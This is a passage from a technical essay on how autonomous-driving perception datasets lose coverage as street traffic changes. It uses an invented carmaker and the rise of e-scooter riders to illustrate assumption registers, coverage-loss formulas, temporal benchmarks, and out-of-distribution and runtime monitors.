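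*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold over a stated exposure, which is either a length of time or a number of events. An instruction such as "watch for scooters" specifies none of these. The paper also links every indicator to the claims, assumptions and evidence it bears on, so that when the metric crosses its threshold, engineers know which parts of the safety case to reopen.

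The invented carmaker could have written the following entry in late 2017. Segways and hoverboards were already on sale, so the safety team could have known about powered stand-up devices without predicting the scooter boom. The figures are invented.

| Field | Entry: powered stand-up devices on the carriageway |
|---|---|
| Assumption | People standing on a powered device (e-scooter, Segway, hoverboard, electric skateboard) are so rare on the carriageway that the detector needs no label for them. The planner's assumption that a "pedestrian" moves at walking or running pace depends on this. |
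| Date and place of evidence | March 2016 to October 2017, in Hamburg, Lyon and Turin. Of 40,000 labelled people on the carriageway, 6 (0.015%) stood on such a device. Version 2.1 of the label guide counts them as pedestrians. |
| Indicator | The share of such people among 10,000 people on the carriageway. Each quarter, annotators label a fresh random sample from new recordings across the ODD. |
| Value that triggers review | 0.1%, or 10 people in 10,000. Regardless of the count, any of these also triggers a review: a law that admits such devices to the carriageway, an announced rental scheme in a city within the ODD, or one collision or near miss with a rider. |
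| Owner | The head of perception safety, with a named deputy. |
| Action | Within two weeks, test the emergency brake in simulation against upright figures moving at 25 km/h. Within six weeks, decide whether the planner must allow for that speed in every "pedestrian", whether to restrict the function, and whether to add a label and collect new data. |

The indicator relies on human annotators because the detector labels riders as pedestrians. If the carmaker had counted riders in the detector's output, the count would have stayed at zero no matter how many there were.

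The value of 0.1% follows from the earlier formula for the error rate on the road. Suppose the detector's error rate on the old mix is $R_P = 2\%$ and the safety case tolerates at most $R_{\max} = 2.5\%$. Nobody has measured the error rate on riders, $R_N$, so the cautious choice is 100%. The largest tolerable share of riders is then

$$\pi_{\max} = \frac{R_{\max} - R_P}{R_N - R_P} = \frac{0.5}{98} \approx 0.51\%.$$

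The review has to start well before riders reach that share. If the share doubles every six months and the team needs a year to collect data and release a new version, the share will quadruple in that year. The trigger has to be a quarter of 0.51%, or about 0.13%, rounded down to 0.1% in the entry.

The sample size matters as much as the threshold. If the true share is 0.13%, a random sample of 1,000 people has a more than one-in-four chance of containing no riders, while a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain some. Because the calculation doesn't account for severity, the entry also lists a single collision or near miss as a separate trigger.

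### What to store with the data

To repeat the count, a later team needs to know when and where each recording was made and which rules the annotators followed. The date on a file is not enough, because if annotators tidy up the boxes in 2025, the dataset gets a new modification date but still shows the streets of 2017. The Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework, a scheme for describing datasets, distinguishes between the period the data covers, the dates it was issued or modified, and the period for which it is valid. The metadata scheme in *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) also has fields for a version number and for notes on what changed since the previous version.

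The label guide needs a version number because a change in its definitions can look like a change in the world. Rasch and Pai do not count a person pushing a scooter as a rider. If a later guide did, the share of riders in the data would rise even with no more scooters on the street. Medicine has the same problem. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) warns that the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two editions of the international classification of diseases, may affect statistics on deaths and injuries.

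Two guidance documents treat time as a property of the data. One is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it names nine safety properties of datasets: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. In their own short definition, *temporality* means that a dataset's makers have considered ageing, drift, or policies for refreshing and versioning it.

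Abbaspour and colleagues looked for evidence of these properties in the published descriptions of well-known driving datasets. For temporality, they found no evidence in KITTI and only partial evidence in nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, which lack an explicit policy on drift. In their comparison, only TensorFlow Data Validation, a tool that checks data for drift, had explicit evidence. Researchers mostly use the public datasets to compare algorithms, and a fixed dataset is an advantage for that. A carmaker that trains on one of them has to write its own policy on drift.

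The other document is the *Data Safety Guidance* of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), a professional network for safety engineers. Version 3.7 lists 23 properties of data, several of which deal with time. *Timeliness* means that the data is as up to date as its use requires, and *lifetime* concerns when it expires. *History* is an audit trail of changes, *traceability* is a link back to the source, and *fidelity* is how well the data matches the real thing it represents. By 2019, the carmaker's 2017 dataset could have lost timeliness and fidelity even with a perfect history and full traceability.

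The guidance also warns that data valid in a system at one time may not be valid in the same system later. It attributes some ageing to events outside the system, such as the discovery of a new drug interaction. The Safety-Critical Systems Club issued version 4.0 in February 2026, according to its *Data Safety Initiative* page.

### Changes with and without advance notice

Some changes have dates that are known in advance. A government usually enacts a new road sign before drivers see it, a road authority plans its roadworks, and carmakers show new models before selling them. The register can hold a calendar entry for each of these changes, so the team can start work before the change happens.

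Knowing the date of a change is rarely enough to decide what the dataset should contain. A road authority may take years to replace an old sign, and the detector needs both designs in the meantime. A team that deletes the old images on the day the law takes effect therefore creates a new gap. A new car may arrive late or sell badly. Roadworks have a known place and period, but drivers may also encounter a temporary layout that appears on neither the old map nor the new one.

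Other changes come without notice, but developers don't have to predict them when they write an entry in the register. Before 2020, a developer of face recognition could have written "Fewer than 1% of travellers cover their mouth and nose" simply by describing the photographs, without thinking of a pandemic. An indicator attached to that entry would have crossed its threshold within weeks or months of people starting to wear masks.

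Nobody will think of every assumption, so the register also needs a general entry, such as "Annotators can assign every moving object on the carriageway to a label in guide 2.1." Its indicator could be the share of objects that annotators mark as "other" or label differently from one another. This would probably detect delivery robots, but it is least reliable for new things that resemble old ones. It might miss scooter riders, for example, because annotators with an old guide may all label them "pedestrian".

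### Expiry dates and triggers

Jaradat and Graydon (2014) warn in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* that evidence in a safety case can become invalid when the system's surroundings change, and that the effect may not be obvious. Their method highlights the parts of a safety case that a change affects. It suits developers who are altering a system and so know they have something to analyse. When the street changes but the car stays the same, nobody files a change request, so either a date or a trigger has to start the review.

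A fixed expiry date works even if nobody knows what will change. It requires no indicator, and an auditor can check it at a glance. It also forces somebody to look at slow changes that never seem urgent.

The weakness of a fixed review date is that the world doesn't change on a schedule. If changes arrive at random and the team reviews its data every $T$ years, the delay between a change and the next review is $T/2$ years on average and $T$ at worst. If the share of scooter riders doubles every six months, it could quadruple between two yearly reviews and quadruple again during the year needed for the repair. A review can also come too early, and reviewers who have found nothing five times may sign the sixth report without looking. The Safety-Critical Systems Club includes both "too early" and "too late" among its prompts for finding hazards in the lifetime of data. A single date for the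 whole dataset is worse, because pictures of kerbs stay useful for much longer than a count of scooters.

A trigger directs effort to the failing assumption and can fire within weeks. But it only covers assumptions in the register, and it can fail without anyone noticing. If the team stops drawing the quarterly sample, it will see no riders, whether or not there are any on the street. Small changes can also add up. If five entries each allow the error rate to rise by 0.5 percentage points, and each accounts for a rise of 0.4, the error rate goes from 2% to 4% without any trigger firing.

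Dates and triggers fail in different ways, so an entry is stronger with both, and the review is held at whichever comes first. The scooter entry would gain a seventh field, "Review no later than October 2018." At the scheduled review, the team should do what triggers can't: confirm that the indicators still receive data, add up the changes that stayed below the trigger thresholds, and have people watch recent recordings without a list of what to look for.

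The register must also state what happens if the date passes without a review. If every car must stop driving, managers will be under pressure to extend the date, but if nothing happens, they can ignore it. A workable compromise is to restrict the function, for example by lowering its top speed in cities, until somebody renews the evidence.

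## Calculating how much coverage has been lost

When a trigger in the register fires, the safety team knows the street has changed, but not how much of the coverage claim still holds. Because coverage weights each category by its frequency, the team can calculate the loss from a list of the categories the data covers and a recent count of what cars encounter.

### Coverage as a sum of frequencies

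Sort the road users in the ODD into categories, such as walkers, cyclists and people in wheelchairs. Let $p_t(k)$ be the share of all encounters at time $t$ that belong to category $k$, so that the shares add up to 1. Let $S$ be the set of categories that the dataset covers adequately. Coverage at time $t$ is the sum of the shares of the categories in $S$:

$$C(t) = \sum_{k \in S} p_t(k).$$

If the system went on sale at time $t_0$, the coverage loss since then is $C(t_0) - C(t)$. The set $S$ has no time index because the dataset does not change. The team needs to define "adequately" before counting, for example as at least 2,000 labelled examples and a low error rate on held-back images.

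Here is an invented example. At release, the categories in $S$ make up 99% of encounters, and the other 1% consists of rarities such as people on horseback. Two years later, scooter riders, who were absent before, make up 6% of all encounters. Everything else shrinks in proportion to fill the remaining 94%, so coverage is now

$$C(t) = 0.94 \times 0.99 = 0.9306, \text{ or } 93.06\%.$$

Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of the road users in covered categories and 2% of all others, including scooter riders. Its overall miss rate is then

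$$\text{at release: } 0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 2\% = 0.119\%,$$
$$\text{two years later: } 0.9306 \times 0.1\% + 0.0694 \times 2\% \approx 0.232\%.$$

In 100,000 encounters, misses rise from 119 to 232, and 120 of the 232 involve scooter riders. But average accuracy falls only from 99.88% to 99.77%, a change few people would notice in a quarterly report.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 2%. If the detector missed 20% of the road users in uncovered categories, its overall miss rate would rise from about 0.3% to about 1.5% for the same fall in coverage. So a team needs to estimate both the new category's share and the detector's miss rate on it. The example also leaves out riders whom the detector finds but labels "pedestrian", which was the more common error in the test by Apurv and colleagues.

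*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) defines blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states with fewer than $\tau$ examples in the data, where a state is a combination of conditions. This equals one minus coverage if "adequately" means "with at least $\tau$ examples". The paper also proposes a version that weights each state's probability by its risk, which would let a carmaker count a missed child as worse than a missed traffic cone.

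Before release, a team can estimate part of the blind-spot mass with a method by the statistician I. J. Good. The number of states that appear exactly once in a sample, divided by the sample size, approximates the probability that the next observation is a state not yet seen. If 8 kinds of road user each appear once among 40,000 people, the estimate is 0.02%. The method assumes that the next observation comes from the same distribution as the sample, so it only estimates gaps that existed from the start. In 2017, the carmaker could have used it to estimate how much of that year's traffic its data missed, but not the share of scooters in 2019.

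In their experiments, Pal and colleagues used each state's share of the sample as its probability, so a state with no examples got a probability of zero. A carmaker who took $p_t(k)$ from the old dataset this way would calculate no loss from scooters, so the frequencies have to come from a new count.

The percentage also depends on how finely the team divides the world into states. Pal and colleagues first sorted recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 activities. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, though the data was the same. They report that about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples, both for finely divided motion data and for hospital admissions. But the hospital data had only 275 admissions, sorted by diagnosis code, so most codes were bound to have few examples.

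Categories can also be too broad. If "face" is a single category, the arrival of masks adds nothing to the calculated coverage loss, even if the dataset contains no masked faces. A team should therefore publish its list of categories with the percentage, and recalculate the old figure whenever it splits or adds a category.

### A checklist score that stays at 100%

Many coverage scores for driving data do not measure current frequencies. In 2024 de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, proposed four scores for recorded driving. One of them checks the data against a list of tags derived from the ODD. It uses scenario categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". Combining every tag with every category gives $m$ pairs. Let $N_i$ be the number of recorded scenarios that fit pair $i$. If the team wants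 at least $n$ examples of every pair, the score is the average degree to which the pairs reach that number:

$$K(n) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min\Bigl(1, \frac{N_i}{n}\Bigr).$$

The minimum prevents extra examples of common scenarios from making up for too few examples of rare ones. De Gelder and colleagues applied the score to HighD, a dataset of drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways, with 18 tags and 10 scenario categories. The score was 100% for $n = 10$, but some rare pairs fell short for $n = 100$. For example, there were 13 examples of a car merging into an occupied lane while another vehicle changes lanes to the left.

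Every quantity in the formula is fixed once the team has recorded its data and written its list. A carmaker that scored 100% in 2017 with a similar list for city streets would still score 100% in 2019, even though coverage in the invented example had fallen to 93.06% by then.

If somebody added "scooter rider" as a nineteenth tag and the data had no example of it, the score would drop to 18/19, or 94.7%. This is close to 93.06% only by coincidence. Every tag has equal weight, so the score would be 94.7% whether scooter riders made up 6% of encounters or 0.01%.

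De Gelder and colleagues deliberately use a closed list. They follow earlier work on robot testing, which argued that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. Both requirements need a known total. During collection, such a score helps identify the combinations that still lack examples.

Their other three scores measure whether the scenario categories account for what is in the recordings. The first is the share of moments that fall within at least one scenario. On HighD it was about 75%, and adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised it to 100%. The second is the share of nearby road users who have a main part in at least one scenario, and the third also considers how long they have that part. A carmaker could calculate these scores on new recordings, and a scooter rider who fits no scenario would lower them. But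 if the software labels the rider "pedestrian", the rider fits the pedestrian scenarios and the scores do not change.

De Gelder and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how well the ODD matches the conditions that a vehicle actually meets.

### A bound on the rise in errors

Counting categories and estimating a miss rate for each is laborious. Learning theory offers what looks like a shortcut, a limit on how much the error can rise, calculated only from how much the world has changed. Let $P$ be the distribution of encounters (images with their correct labels) when the team collected its data, and $Q$ the distribution now. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event $A$:

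$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_{A} \, |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

"The detector makes an error" is itself an event, so its probability cannot differ by more than this distance. If $\epsilon_P$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the old and new error rates, then

$$\epsilon_Q \le \epsilon_P + d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) credits this bound to Ben-David and colleagues (2010).

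In the invented example, the probability that a road user is on a scooter rose from 0 to 6%, the largest change for any event. The distance is therefore 6 percentage points, provided each old category still looks the same. Under the bound, the miss rate could rise from 0.119% to at most 6.119%. It actually rises by 0.113 points, less than a fiftieth of what the bound allows.

The bound is so loose because it allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses every scooter rider. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* calls it over-pessimistic because the inputs a real classifier gets wrong can't be just any set.

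The bound is loose, and it also doesn't rank changes by danger. If cyclists grow from 5% of traffic to 20%, the distance is 15 points, more than twice the distance for scooters. Yet if the dataset covers cyclists as well as it covers everyone else, the miss rate hardly changes. A carmaker that relied on the bound would review bicycles before scooters. The bound gives a guarantee when the distance is tiny, but few streets change so little in a year.

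The distance is also difficult to estimate from a finite sample and tends to be very large, according to *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey of methods for training models on one domain and using them in another. The 6 points come from a short list of categories to which somebody had already added scooters. Without that list, a team would have to compare distributions of images, which differ in many ways that don't affect the detector.

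*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a refined version of the bound, with separate terms for the change in the inputs and the change in the rule that assigns the labels. The second term matters for the repainted kerbside strip, where a familiar image can need a new label. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* describes another version, which counts only the differences that a given family of models can detect. It also includes a term for the lowest combined error that any one model in the family could achieve on the old and new distributions. A team needs labelled examples from the new distribution to estimate that term, and with those it could measure the detector's error directly.

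### Why old data cannot stand in for a new category

If the mix of road users has changed, a team can try to correct the old data by giving each example a weight. The weight is the category's present share divided by its share in the dataset:

$$w(k) = \frac{p_t(k)}{p_{t_0}(k)}.$$

When cyclists go from 5% to 20% of the traffic, each old picture of a cyclist gets a weight of 4, and every other picture gets a weight of about 0.84. Engineers can use these weights to retrain the detector or to recalculate its test result for the new mix.

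Reweighting works well on some driving data. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) describes road tests in three separate weeks. The mix of situations changed between weeks, with more U-turns on some routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary changes to the road. Reweighting the first week's results to match the two later weeks left relative errors of only 0.96% and 0.50%. Reweighting needs the datasets to contain much the same situations in different proportions, which is probably true of weeks of testing by the same fleet.

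For scooter riders the old share is zero, so the weight would be 6% divided by zero. Reweighting cannot make up for pictures that the dataset doesn't contain. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical example: if a dataset for predicting heart failure includes only men, reweighting cannot make it resemble a population that is half women.

A few old examples help less than one might expect. In the carmaker's register, 6 of 40,000 people stood on a Segway or a similar device. To represent 6% of encounters, each of them would need a weight of 400. Statisticians describe the cost of such unequal weights by the effective sample size,

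$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. Here it falls from 40,000 to about 1,600, and more than half the new result for riders could hang on the clothes and posture of four people. *Mandoline* (2021), a paper on evaluating models after a shift, demonstrates the same collapse with artificial data in which the old and new distributions barely overlap.

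*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) extends reweighting to new data that resembles nothing in the training set. The method splits a small labelled sample from the new distribution into examples that resemble the training data and examples that do not. It uses the first group to calculate weights for the old data and trains directly on the second, so it still needs labelled examples of anything new, such as pictures of scooter riders.

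### How quickly data ages in other fields

The calculations so far describe a change that has already happened. To plan ahead, a carmaker would like to know how much accuracy a model loses per year as its training dataset ages. Researchers have measured this, mostly in fields other than driving, by training models on older data and testing them on newer data.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the best-known collection of such tests, assembled five timestamped datasets and defined six tasks on them. For each task, it trained a model on the years before a cut-off, then compared the model's score on held-back examples from those years with its score on later years. For example, the portrait task used US school photographs from 1930 to 1969 for training and photographs from 1970 to 2013 for testing. The table gives the results for ordinary training. All scores are accuracies except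 the one for deaths in hospital, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk.

| Task | Score on training years (%) | Score on later years (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of the person in a school portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
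| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Subject of a research paper | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

Yao and colleagues summarise the results as an average drop of 20%, but the drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. None of the 13 training methods they compared, including several designed to cope with change, was consistently better than ordinary training. Accuracy did not always fall steadily with time. The models did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

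These numbers do not describe a typical dataset, because Yao and colleagues kept only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. They also required the change to be gradual. For the headlines, they kept only the 11 topics that appeared in every year, which excluded new topics.

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) later tested whether some models lose accuracy more slowly than others. It trained a new copy of each model at every cut-off, using all data up to that date, and tested each copy on every period. On the school portraits, convolutional networks, which process an image by combining small local patterns, were the most accurate within their training years, at up to about 93%. Their accuracy also fell the most, by nearly 14 points on average over later years. A simple network with no built-in information about where things are in an image lost only 7 points, falling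 from 69% to 62%.

Holzinger and Colletti advise developers not to choose a model by its held-back score alone, and the tests on masked faces support this. But a model that declines more slowly is not always better. The convolutional networks lost 14 points but still averaged 79% on later years, well above the simple network. Their lead disappeared only when the gap between training and testing became very long. The larger models within a family also tended to lose accuracy faster on the portraits, so the effect of design is hard to separate from that of size.

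Networks that other teams had trained on large general collections, and that Holzinger and Colletti left mostly unchanged, lost 8 to 10 points. Some of that stability may be an artefact, because many of those collections contain recent pictures from the web. A model nominally trained on portraits up to 1950 may have been built on a network that had already been trained on modern faces.

A drop in accuracy may also mean that the newer data is harder for any model. To separate the two causes, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, compare the old model with one trained on data from the later period. If $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy at time $\tau$ of a model trained at time $t$, they calculate

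$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)},$$

and cap it at 1. Their *Temporal Adaptation Score* averages this kind of comparison over several later periods. For one model, around 1970, accuracy on the portraits was 99% within the training period and 77% afterwards, but the score was about 90%. A newly trained model would also have struggled with the later portraits, so most of the drop did not come from the age of the data.

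Iovine and colleagues also define a *Stability Horizon*, the longest time after training at which $g$ is still above a chosen threshold, and a *Drift Horizon*, the time until accumulated changes in accuracy pass a limit. For a model updated with each year's satellite images, the average Stability Horizon was 5.1 years. But the threshold was 0.6, so a model that had lost almost 40% of the achievable accuracy still counted as stable. The average Drift Horizon of 6.4 years is even less informative, because they looked at most six years ahead and entered a 7 whenever a model did not reach the limit, which happened for eight of the ten starting years.

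A carmaker could not use these thresholds, and even a much stricter one would fail on the scooter example. A new detector that covered scooter riders would be 99.88% accurate, compared with 99.77% for the old one. The ratio of old to new accuracy is 0.999, even though the old detector misses almost twice as many people. Comparing miss rates instead of accuracies would show this difference.

In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measure ageing as a loss of data rather than accuracy. They trained small language models to predict the next word in Reddit posts from different periods between 2006 and 2018, and tested each model on later posts. They then calculated how much current text a model would need to do equally well. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) calls the ratio of this amount to the amount of old text the effectiveness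 of the old data. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text trained a model as well as 50 megabytes of current text.

Valavi and colleagues also prove that there is a limit to how much collecting more old data can help. A model trained on unlimited old text learns the old distribution perfectly, but the difference between the old and present distributions remains as an error. A finite amount of current text is enough to match that model's performance. One cause they give is the appearance of new elements. No amount of text from 1900 contains the word "iPhone", just as street images from before scooters contain no scooter riders.

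None of these rates applies to carmakers' datasets. Data for finding pedestrians in street scenes probably ages more slowly than data for judging sex from hairstyles, and a seven-year half-life for Reddit posts is no guide to how long a picture of a kerb stays useful. The portraits, product reviews and research papers that Holzinger and Colletti used also have fixed sets of labels, so the experiments measure changes in appearance, frequency and meaning, but not the arrival of new categories. Carmakers can still use the method, and the experiments show that the rate of ageing varies widely between tasks and between models.

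### Testing on data newer than the training data

Before release, a carmaker can run the same kind of experiment on its own recordings. It trains a model on the older recordings and tests it on the newer ones, because a random split would hide any ageing.

The invented carmaker has recordings from March 2016 to October 2017. Training on the first year and testing on the rest would partly compare winter with summer, so the team should match the seasons:

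1. Train one detector on recordings from March to October 2016, holding back a random part for testing.
2. Train a second detector of the same design on an equal amount of data from March to October 2017, again holding back a part.
3. Test both detectors on the part held back from 2017.
4. Subtract the second detector's miss rate from the first's. The difference is the loss from one year of ageing.

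The second detector serves the same purpose as the newly trained model in the metric by Iovine and colleagues. Without it, the team might mistake the effect of harder streets for ageing. The cities, cameras and label guide should also be the same in both years. If the team starts from a pretrained network, its training data must not include pictures taken after October 2016, or the test will understate the loss.

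If the first detector's result were 0.135% and the second's 0.128%, the loss would be 0.007 percentage points a year. A difference that small can easily be due to chance, so the team needs a great many test encounters and should train each detector several times. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the score on later portraits had a standard deviation of 6 points over three training runs. With a longer archive, the team can repeat the comparison for several cut-off dates and gaps to check whether the loss grows steadily. The team then uses all the data to train the detector it will sell.

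This test suits slow changes, such as new car models joining the traffic or shifts in coat fashions, because it extrapolates from the past. At 0.007 points a year, the released detector's miss rate would go from 0.119% to 0.133% in two years. In the scooter example it reaches 0.232%, which the test could not predict because scooters had not yet arrived when the rate of change was measured between 2016 and 2017. A face recognition developer who ran the test in 2019 would also have failed to anticipate masks.

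The test can even miss a new category that is already in the newest recordings. If annotators follow the old guide and label the first few scooter riders "pedestrian", a detector that gives the same label is scored as correct.

The team can simulate the sudden arrival of a new kind of road user by hiding a category it already has. It removes every picture with a cyclist from the training data, retrains the detector, and measures what share of cyclists the detector misses. If it misses 8%, the team can use that as a rough guess for an unknown future road user. If the new road user reached 6% of encounters, the overall miss rate would be $0.94 \times 0.119\% + 0.06 \times 8\% \approx 0.59\%$, about five times the rate at release. Repeating the test with motorcyclists and wheelchair users would give a range of miss rates, since some new road users will resemble known ones more than others do.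 The 6% is still an assumption, and the team can replace it only by counting road users after release.

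## Detecting change from the fleet and from outside sources

A carmaker that wants to count scooter riders after release needs recordings from the road, but its cars produce far more data than it can keep. *A Data-Driven Novelty Score for Diverse In-Vehicle Data Recording* (Reis, Ransiek and colleagues, 2025) puts the raw data from a modern test vehicle at up to 20 gigabits per second, or 9 terabytes an hour. Software in the car therefore has to choose which moments to save, and people look at only a small part of those. If the software uses the wrong criteria, it may delete every recording of a scooter rider.

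### Detectors of unfamiliar objects

An out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, usually works with numbers that the perception network already produces. Some detectors use the network's *features*, the list of numbers that represents an object internally, and measure how far they are from the features of the training objects. Others use the network's scores for its known categories and treat an object as unfamiliar if no category scores well. A car's computer can usually run either calculation, and many detectors need no pictures of unknown objects.

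Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, built a feature-based detector of unknown objects for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They trained a small extra network to match each object's features to a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian", as represented by CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. The detector flags any object that matches none of the sentences for known categories. They tested it on the public driving dataset nuScenes, with nine kinds of object kept out of the training scenes. With one version of the underlying perception network, the new detector was much better than an older method that makes artificial unknowns by rescaling known objects. With another version, the older method missed fewer unknown objects.

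Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of known objects pass, as Kösel and colleagues note. The other 5% trigger false alarms, which can outnumber correct ones when unknown objects are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags half of all scooter riders. If riders make up 6% of 100,000 encounters, it flags 3,000 riders and 4,700 known road users. But a carmaker wants the warning much earlier, when riders make up perhaps 0.1% of encounters. At that point, the detector flags 50 riders and about 5,000 known road users, so 99% of its alarms are false.

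Published scores can hide this problem. The most common one, *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown object gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen known one. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all thresholds. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares several versions of one LiDAR detector. The weakest had an AUROC of 94.54% but an average precision of 2.09%. The best version's AUROC was only five points higher, at 99.53%, but its average precision was 74.24%. At the threshold that catches 95% of unknowns, the false-alarm rate was 22.51% for the weakest version and 1.43% for the best.

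These gains are recent. The 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* still described the research on LiDAR as relatively limited and without a dedicated benchmark.

A detector that scores objects can score only those the perception network has found. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, took a standard network trained on the driving dataset BDD100k and showed it photographs of unfamiliar things. It reported no objects in 59% of the images in one set and 45% in another. The detector cannot raise an alarm for such an image, and the usual evaluation metrics leave it out. The methods that Montoya and colleagues tested identified only about 3% to 9% of the unknown objects.

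These rates do not apply directly to scooters because the photographs came from general collections and mostly did not resemble road scenes. For networks trained on everyday photographs, Montoya and colleagues also tested unknowns that resembled a known category, such as a fox for a network trained to recognize dogs. The methods identified more of these, about 14%, but the networks also misclassified them as known objects more often than unknowns that were less similar to a known category.

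### The rider who raises no alarm

Scooter riders look much like pedestrians, and when Apurv and colleagues ran an older network on street scenes, it labelled most of the riders "person". A network that has learned to tell people from cars can rely on a head, a torso and legs, which a rider also has. Its training never rewarded it for detecting the board under the rider's feet.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this argument more generally in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network learns the differences it needs to separate its known categories, but its training doesn't require it to learn what separates all of them from something else. It may therefore compute the same features for a known object and a new one. High confidence only means that "person" fits much better than "car" or "bicycle", which can also be true of an unfamiliar object.

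Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with the cats'. A standard feature-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing would score 0.5. They also tested confidence-based detectors on 14 networks trained on a large collection of everyday images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unknown ones on average.

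Moving the threshold does not help when riders and pedestrians get the same scores. A threshold strict enough to flag half the riders would also flag half the pedestrians, and the carmaker would spend a lot of money reviewing pedestrians at random.

One remedy is to train the network with an extra category, "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Similarly, a carmaker that trained the extra category on dogs and shopping trolleys could not expect it to catch scooter riders. Another remedy is to train the network to give low confidence scores to a large collection of images from outside its categories. In the test by Li and colleagues,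 this improved the detection of most new categories but reduced accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than 10%.

Monitors of operating conditions also miss new kinds of road user, because a new road user need not change the conditions they measure. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, calculate how much to trust a self-parking car's object detector from measurements such as light, fog, rain and speed. Their list of traffic participants includes only drivers and pedestrians, and a scooter rider changes none of the measurements.

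*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) instead describes a monitor that learns from labelled driving data which combinations of weather, scene, time of day and image quality lead to errors. The paper reports that, on the data used, this monitor made the system safer than competing monitors did, without stopping it more often. But one of the paper's examples of trustworthy conditions is a city street in clear daylight, where a car is likely to meet scooters. The monitor could learn that scooters cause errors there only from new data in which somebody had marked the system's mistakes on scooter riders.

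### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Researchers also disagree about whether a monitor should look for unusual inputs at all. Ferreira and colleagues, as described earlier, would judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports some of the experiments behind that view and argues that the usual tests can create a false sense of safety.

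Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, and counted how many of a network's errors it caught. Even when the unfamiliar images all belonged to new categories, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments, because the network made those errors on familiar images. On altered images, such a detector can also reject many correct answers. At one level of added brightness, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so rejecting all the brightened images would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

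The same paper gives part of the reply. The network has no correct label for a truly new category, so every justified alarm about one is also an alarm about an error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, 2026) adds that different monitors catch different threats and should work together. Its example is a system that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the permitted approach. Another compares the picture's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of visual complexity) with those of the training pictures. A third looks for abnormal values inside the network. Fog does not change the aircraft's position, so the first monitor cannot detect it, but the other two might.

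A team checking whether its dataset has aged has a further reason to look for unusual inputs. If the car brakes correctly for a scooter rider, an error monitor won't flag the encounter, even though it is evidence against the dataset's claimed coverage. Guérin's criterion suits software that has a fraction of a second to reject a bad prediction, but it is too narrow for deciding whether the dataset still represents the streets.

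Both kinds of monitor can miss the scooter rider, because the image produces ordinary features and "pedestrian" is a correct output under the old label guide.

### Comparing whole months of traffic

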